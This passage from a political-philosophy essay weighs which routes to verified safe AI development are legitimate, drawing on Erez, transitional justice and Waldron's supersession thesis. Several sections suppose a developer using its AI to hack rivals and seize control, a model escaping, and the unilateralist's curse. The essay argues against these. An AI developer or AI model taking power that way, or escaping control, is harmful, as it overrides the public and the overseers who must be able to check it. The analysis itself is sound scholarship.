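How bad things are now affects what people may do about them. Rawls thought that people in a nearly just society should limit themselves to peaceful civil disobedience, but that they might go further against severe injustice. Similarly, an engineer who leaks test records has a better excuse if her company hides its breaches than if it publishes them. An ideal might help to show how bad things are, but the engineer can tell how badly her company behaves from what it hid and who got hurt, without comparing it to an ideal company.

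### Goals that only illegitimate power could achieve

Political philosophers have long argued about whether human selfishness limits what we can reasonably aim for. Erez (2023), in *Motivational Facts, Legitimacy, and the Justification of Political Ideals*, thinks they have focused too much on whether people could bring themselves to act well. Because politics involves some people trying to change what others do, he asks what would make them act well and whether anyone may legitimately do it. On his view, an ideal is not fully justified if only an illegitimate use of power would get people to act as it requires.

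Erez's main example is a society without private property that would give people more equal opportunities than ours does. Human nature doesn't prevent such a society, since members of Israeli kibbutzim have held property in common. But getting a whole modern country to give up private property might take more than arguments and incentives. Erez concludes that if it would take illegitimate coercion, the society isn't a justified goal for people like us, however attractive it looks.

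He applies the same reasoning to an arrangement that would survive only through illegitimate power, which he considers unjustified even if people reached it fairly.

Erez distinguishes this from counting moral costs. A government that tortured people to make them vote would act against the values that give it a right to rule, and adding up the pain and the extra votes would leave this out. He doesn't say which theory of legitimacy is correct. Some liberals would allow little beyond persuasion and incentives, whereas some realists would mainly ask whether an action helps the state keep order. So his argument alone can't show that a particular AI policy is illegitimate.

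It also does not change people's own duties. Erez points out that adultery may be wrong even though no state could legitimately stamp it out. Similarly, a developer may have a duty to let outsiders check its models even if the only way to make it do so would be to threaten its employees' families.

An unpopular step isn't necessarily illegitimate, though. Erez accepts Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith's distinction between actual moral costs and those that people only believe exist. A chief executive may sincerely feel that inspectors violate his rights. If he has no right to keep them out, his resentment makes inspections harder to introduce without making them less just.

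Attitudes can change as well, so a goal that requires force today may need only persuasion in 20 years. Erez replies that the further ahead such a prediction reaches, the less reliable it is and the heavier the burden of proof on the goal's defenders. He also agrees with Gilabert that people can have duties to make a goal easier to reach, as long as they use legitimate means. For AI, that might mean training auditors now and publishing evidence about the danger, so that a later government has less need for force.

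### What a just change owes to victims

Transitional justice is how societies deal with past wrongs as they emerge from war or repression, through measures such as trials, truth commissions, reparations and amnesties. The people who write about it have thought hardest about whether a society can become just without making amends. Comparisons with AI need care, since frontier AI has not made anyone suffer anything like apartheid.

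Murphy argued in *The Conceptual Foundations of Transitional Justice* (2017) that transitional justice aims to transform a society, for example by establishing the rule of law and reducing deep inequalities. She compared this with just war theory, which separates the reasons for going to war from the rules for fighting it. In her comparison, transforming society is the reason for acting, and treating victims and wrongdoers fittingly is part of acting justly.

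Metz (2018), in *Ends and means of transitional justice*, replies that doing right by victims is also an aim. He imagines a society that has completed the transformation but done nothing for the victims, and thinks it should not yet close its truth commission because important work remains. He names Chile and Argentina as countries that bypassed this work. Both later put many officials on trial, which suggests that many of their citizens shared his view.

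Metz seems to be right. If duties to victims applied only to how people carry out a transformation, finishing it would end those duties. In the opening example, the engineers would have a claim to a hearing while the government was setting up the inspections but would lose it once the inspections worked. It is much more plausible that the government still owes them the hearing.

A peaceful transition and justice for victims can conflict. South Africa gave amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes. They didn't have to apologise, and their victims lost the right to sue them. According to most accounts of the negotiations, without an amnesty the talks would have faltered and more people would have died. Metz thinks the amnesty was still unjust to the victims, even if it was the right decision overall.

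A government could face a milder version of this choice over AI. If it wanted developers to reveal every past breach, it might have to promise not to punish them. But it could waive its own fines without cancelling what the developers owe the companies their models attacked. South Africa's negotiators probably couldn't have got such good terms, because the people they needed to persuade still controlled the army.

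Murphy accepts in her 2019 paper that compromises are unavoidable, and she asks when they give victims less than they are owed. She borrows the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's distinction between whether a country has a legal system at all and how good that system is. If all of a country's laws applied only to past actions, nobody could follow them, so Fuller would say that the country didn't meet the minimum for having a legal system. Murphy thinks we should likewise ask whether a process gives victims any justice before asking how much.

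On this test, a developer that pays a hacked company to keep quiet has probably given it no justice, because the payment continues the concealment. A smaller payment with a full public account would at least be a step toward justice. Murphy doesn't specify the minimum. She thinks it depends on the circumstances, and warns that people will set it badly if they listen only to those who did well under the old arrangement.

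A just change therefore requires doing right by its victims, but failing to do so is not a reason to undo the change. The engineers can demand a hearing and compensation, but they can't demand that everyone else give up the inspections.

### When changed circumstances overtake an old wrong

Even a demand for repair may weaken with time. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron argues that a situation that was unjust when it arose may later match what justice requires, because circumstances have changed. He developed this idea, which he calls supersession, to think about land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples.

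*Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht, 2025) gives a simple version of the argument. One group takes another's land. Generations later, the takers' descendants have built their lives there and depend on it to survive. Returning the land would now wrong them, so the original owners' descendants no longer have a claim to get it back.

Suppose a government seizes an AI company's laboratory without paying and turns it into an international testing centre. Fifty years later, every country relies on the centre to find dangerous models. Returning the laboratory to the heirs of the company's owners would endanger people who had nothing to do with the seizure.

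This does not excuse the government for seizing the laboratory. On Waldron's view, the seizure was unjust at the time, and a later change can't make it permissible in advance. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, adds that Waldron shows only that unjustly acquired property may become justly held in certain limited circumstances. The change also normally takes generations, so a government that wronged engineers in 2027 could hardly claim in 2032 that the injustice had been superseded.

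The heirs might still have a claim to something other than the building. Caleb Harrison argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that a change of circumstances can end a claim to restitution, which is the return of what someone took, without ending a claim to reparation. If a thief destroys your bicycle, he can't return it, but he can still pay you and apologise.

Lambrecht agrees but thinks Harrison gives this claim the wrong basis. Harrison holds that people are owed redress when a wrong leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. For later generations, this raises the non-identity problem. A great injustice changes who meets whom and who has children, so many of the victims' descendants would never have existed without it, and it is hard to say that the injustice made them worse off. It is also difficult to trace a loss today back to an event a century ago.

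Lambrecht would base the claim on the wrong itself. He uses Arthur Ripstein's example of a man who sneaks into a house while the owner is away, sleeps in the bed and leaves no trace. The owner loses nothing, but the man has still wronged him.

This fits AI breaches well. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, reads some files and does no damage, the company may have no losses to claim, but it can still demand an explanation, an apology and an assurance that the developer has fixed the fault. But Lambrecht's account doesn't settle how much anyone owes, and his paper is about the claims of individuals rather than those of companies or peoples.

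### Licences that entrench today's leading firms

The four claims have different implications for different routes to verified safety. On one possible route, a legislature licenses today's leading developers on terms they helped to write, and sets requirements that almost nobody else can meet. This wrongs the firms it shuts out and the public, which has to live with standards chosen by the companies it needs protection from.

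If the unfairness to newcomers rules anything out, it rules out only this step and not the goal, because the legislature could reach the same goal by licensing any developer that passed the tests. The unfairness may be tolerable if the licences sharply reduce the danger. It is also fairly easy to make up for, for example by charging the licensed firms for their privileged position and using the money to help newcomers.

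The main worry is that the firms' power will last. In 1975, American regulators recognised three credit-rating agencies. They admitted only a few others over the next 25 years, and mergers reduced the number to three again. In the 2000s, these three gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. In 2006, Congress made it easier for competitors to enter the market, but the same three agencies still account for more than 90 per cent of ratings.

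If licensed AI developers gained similar influence over the tests, the harm would go beyond unfair profits. Outsiders might no longer be able to tell when a safety claim was false, because everyone qualified to judge it would depend on the firms for work. In that case, the legislature would not have achieved verified safe development, even if it said it had.

### Intrusive monitoring of computing

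A government could make sure nobody trains a forbidden model by searching private computers, reading researchers' messages and tracking their movements. But inspectors can already locate most large collections of AI chips with much less intrusive methods. As long as that remains true, the filter rules out the intrusive monitoring but not the goal of preventing forbidden training.

This could change if people became able to train a catastrophic model on a home computer, because a government might then be able to prevent it only by watching everybody permanently. Erez's point about stability would then apply to the end state itself. A regime that could survive only through illegitimate surveillance would not be fully justified, even if it began with a fair vote.

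The harm from the monitoring depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose legislators intend it to last two years, but each year there is only a one in five chance that they end it. It will then last five years on average (1 divided by 0.2). If officials use what they learn to intimidate their critics, and the yearly chance falls to one in 20, the average becomes 20 years. Anyone weighing the monitoring against the danger should therefore consider how long it is likely to last, which may be ten times longer than its supporters intend.

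Powers of this kind have outlasted their justification before. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public found out in 2013. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended the programme in 2015. The secrecy was a large part of the problem, because people couldn't demand an end to a programme they didn't know about.

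A government that stopped monitoring would still owe something to the people it had wrongly investigated. On Lambrecht's account, this would include people whose messages officials read without causing them any loss.

### Rules for states that had no say

The United States and China might agree on strict limits for frontier training and enforce them everywhere by refusing chips to any country that disobeyed. Other governments would have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

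No state has a right to expose the rest of the world to a grave risk of catastrophe, so stopping one from doing so need not wrong it. But its people do have a claim to a say in rules that will shape their economy and safety. The two powers could respect this claim and still set the same limits, so the filter counts against how they made the rules, not against a world that has them.

In an urgent case, the two powers might be justified in leaving other countries out for a year or two, but they would then owe those countries a real chance to revise the rules. If every country depended on the limits fifty years later, a state that had been left out could no longer demand their abolition, but it could still demand a vote.

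Whether the wrong lasts depends on how the rules can change. In 1945, the founders of the United Nations gave five countries a permanent veto in the Security Council. Those countries still have it, partly because any amendment to the UN Charter needs their consent. If the United States and China kept a similar veto over AI rules, the exclusion would become part of the end state. They could also agree at any time to exempt their own military projects, which nobody else could then check.

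### One developer that races ahead

A developer might decide that its rivals are too reckless to trust. It trains models as fast as it can, gets a year ahead, uses its AI to shut down the rivals' training, and announces that nobody may build a frontier model without its approval.

In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested such a plan. The United States would use its monopoly on nuclear weapons to make the Soviet Union accept international control of them, threatening war if necessary. He feared that waiting would lead to a worse war between two nuclear powers. The monopoly ended in 1949, and the war he feared has not happened so far.

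The filter counts most strongly against this route because the developer exposes everyone to the dangers of a race without their agreement, attacks other companies and takes power that nobody gave it. The developer has no defence if a law or treaty could achieve the same safety. Even if nothing else could, its supporters have to rely on the cost claim and on the judgement of a company that stands to gain a great deal.

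Metz might offer them some support, because he disputes Murphy's view that transitional justice requires democracy. He thinks it could be achieved by a small elite that took power after a conflict to protect a minority that a majority vote would endanger. But he thinks undemocratic rule would be unjust in the longer run, and he assumes that the elite establishes the rule of law, compensates victims and has broad public support. A developer that had just hacked its rivals would be far from meeting these conditions.

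Verified safe development needs someone with the authority to reject the developer's safety claims. If no court, government or rival could overrule the winner, nobody would have that authority, and the winner alone would decide whether its models counted as safe. Even if the winner meant well, its lasting power would therefore make the end state unacceptable.

If the developer promptly submitted to inspectors who could shut down its models, the end state might be acceptable. The race and the attacks would still have been wrong, and the developer would owe compensation. But nobody can check a promise to submit to inspectors before the race is over, and by then the developer could break it.

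### Whether a strict filter protects a dangerous status quo

Critics of the filter say it favours the status quo, because almost any large reform wrongs somebody. If that were enough to rule out a goal, developers could go on exposing the public to danger while everyone else searched for a way to reach something better without wronging anyone.

Leon Trotsky attacked this kind of scruple in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), ridiculing the idea that a slave who uses violence to break his chains is no better than the owner who used violence to chain him. Abolishing slavery in the United States took a civil war, and hardly anyone now thinks the war made abolition unjustified.

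Erez takes the objection seriously and sees two ways to understand it. One is the cost claim, that slavery was so terrible that ending it outweighed the wrongs of the war. He points out that unless the goal has infinite value, some means would still be too bad to use, and we can't know whether the means a goal requires are too bad until we ask what they are. This matters for AI because people who count all possible future generations can come close to giving survival infinite value, and could then justify almost anything.

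The other way is to deny that some of the supposed wrongs were wrongs. A slaveholder had no right to own people, so freeing them took nothing that was justly his. This is a better answer to the charge that the filter protects the status quo. A developer has no right to impose a grave risk on the public, so a government doesn't wrong the developer by stopping a dangerous training run, even if the developer loses billions. But jailing an innocent engineer is a wrong on any reasonable view. A filter that counts only real wrongs would therefore rule out jailing the engineer but allow the government to stop the training run.

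The filter should also apply to doing nothing. Transitional injustice includes wrongs that people knowingly leave in place, such as when a government lets dangerous work continue because every reform is imperfect. If every available option involves a serious wrong, a filter that forbids them all can't help people choose, so they have to take the least bad option and make amends afterwards.

Such cases are probably rarer than they look. Lawford-Smith (2012) observes in *Understanding Political Feasibility* that people could once have doubted whether ending slavery or giving women equal rights was feasible. She quotes Räikkä's remark that people tend to reject new proposals as "impossible" or "utopian". She also argues that feasibility comes in degrees and changes over time. Someone who doesn't speak Portuguese can't start speaking it today, but she can enrol in a class. Similarly, a country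 with no independent auditors can't verify a frontier model this year, but it can start training auditors. Anyone who claims that there is no permissible route should therefore say what period the claim covers and what people have done to open one.

### The appeal to emergency

Supporters of harsh measures may answer that there is no time to train anybody. Michael Walzer discussed the most extreme form of this argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought a country might be allowed to break even the rule against killing civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and exceptionally terrible. In his view, Britain's bombing of German cities may have been defensible while Britain stood alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike at them, but most of the civilians died later, when Britain had other ways to win.

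A loss of control over AI could be terrible enough to qualify as an emergency of this kind, but it is much harder to know whether it is imminent. Aircraft could have spotted a German invasion fleet, whereas forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will be able to overpower people, and some doubt that it ever will. An emergency measure also has to work, and jailing engineers at random would not stop a model that had already escaped.

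The people who declare an emergency may also be mistaken. Suppose each of five leading developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it must seize control to save the world. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. This risk is a reason to require the agreement of several people with different interests, even if that causes some delay.

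A developer that helped create the emergency has a further problem. A company that raced to build dangerous models and then claims special powers because they are dangerous is in much the same position as Cohen's kidnapper. Its warning may be true, and the public may have to act on it, but somebody else should hold the powers.

Emergency powers also need an end date that their holder can't change. The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator to deal with a crisis, normally for no more than six months. For centuries, dictators gave up the office on time, but Sulla took it without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. AI makes an end date harder to set, because the danger may last as long as people can build the models. A government could still require a new vote every six months and let the powers lapse if the vote failed.

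An emergency can therefore excuse a wrong if nothing else would avert the disaster, but the people wronged would still have a claim to reparation. Their claim would be especially strong if everyone else were alive because of what was done to them.

### Facts that would decide each case

Most of these verdicts depend on whether unjust power outlasts the change. Some evidence about this would be available within a few years of each reform:

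| Route | Signs that the wrong ended with the step | Signs that it has become part of the end state |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for today's leading firms | New developers get licences, and regulators tighten the tests although the firms object | The same firms hold nearly all the licences and pay most of the experts who judge them |
| Intrusive monitoring | Judges or legislators have narrowed the programme, and auditors can confirm that officials deleted the records | Officials use the records for other purposes, or the public can't find out what they collect |
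| Rules for states that had no say | New members can vote, and a majority can change the rules without the founders' consent | The founders keep a veto or exempt their own projects |
| One developer racing ahead | Inspectors have stopped one of its models against its will | Nobody could stop a model if the developer refused |

Seeing a powerful party lose a dispute is more informative than reading that it could. A developer's promise to obey its inspectors may go untested for years if they never ask for anything it minds giving up. Reformers could test the promise early by making the developer hand over something valuable, such as the final say over its next training run.

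But reversibility isn't always good. If a new government could quickly abolish all the checks, companies might wait for one that would. Reformers need to make the checks hard to remove while keeping the people who run them easy to replace. A constitution could do this by requiring a two-thirds vote to end outside inspection, but only a simple majority to dismiss the chief inspector.
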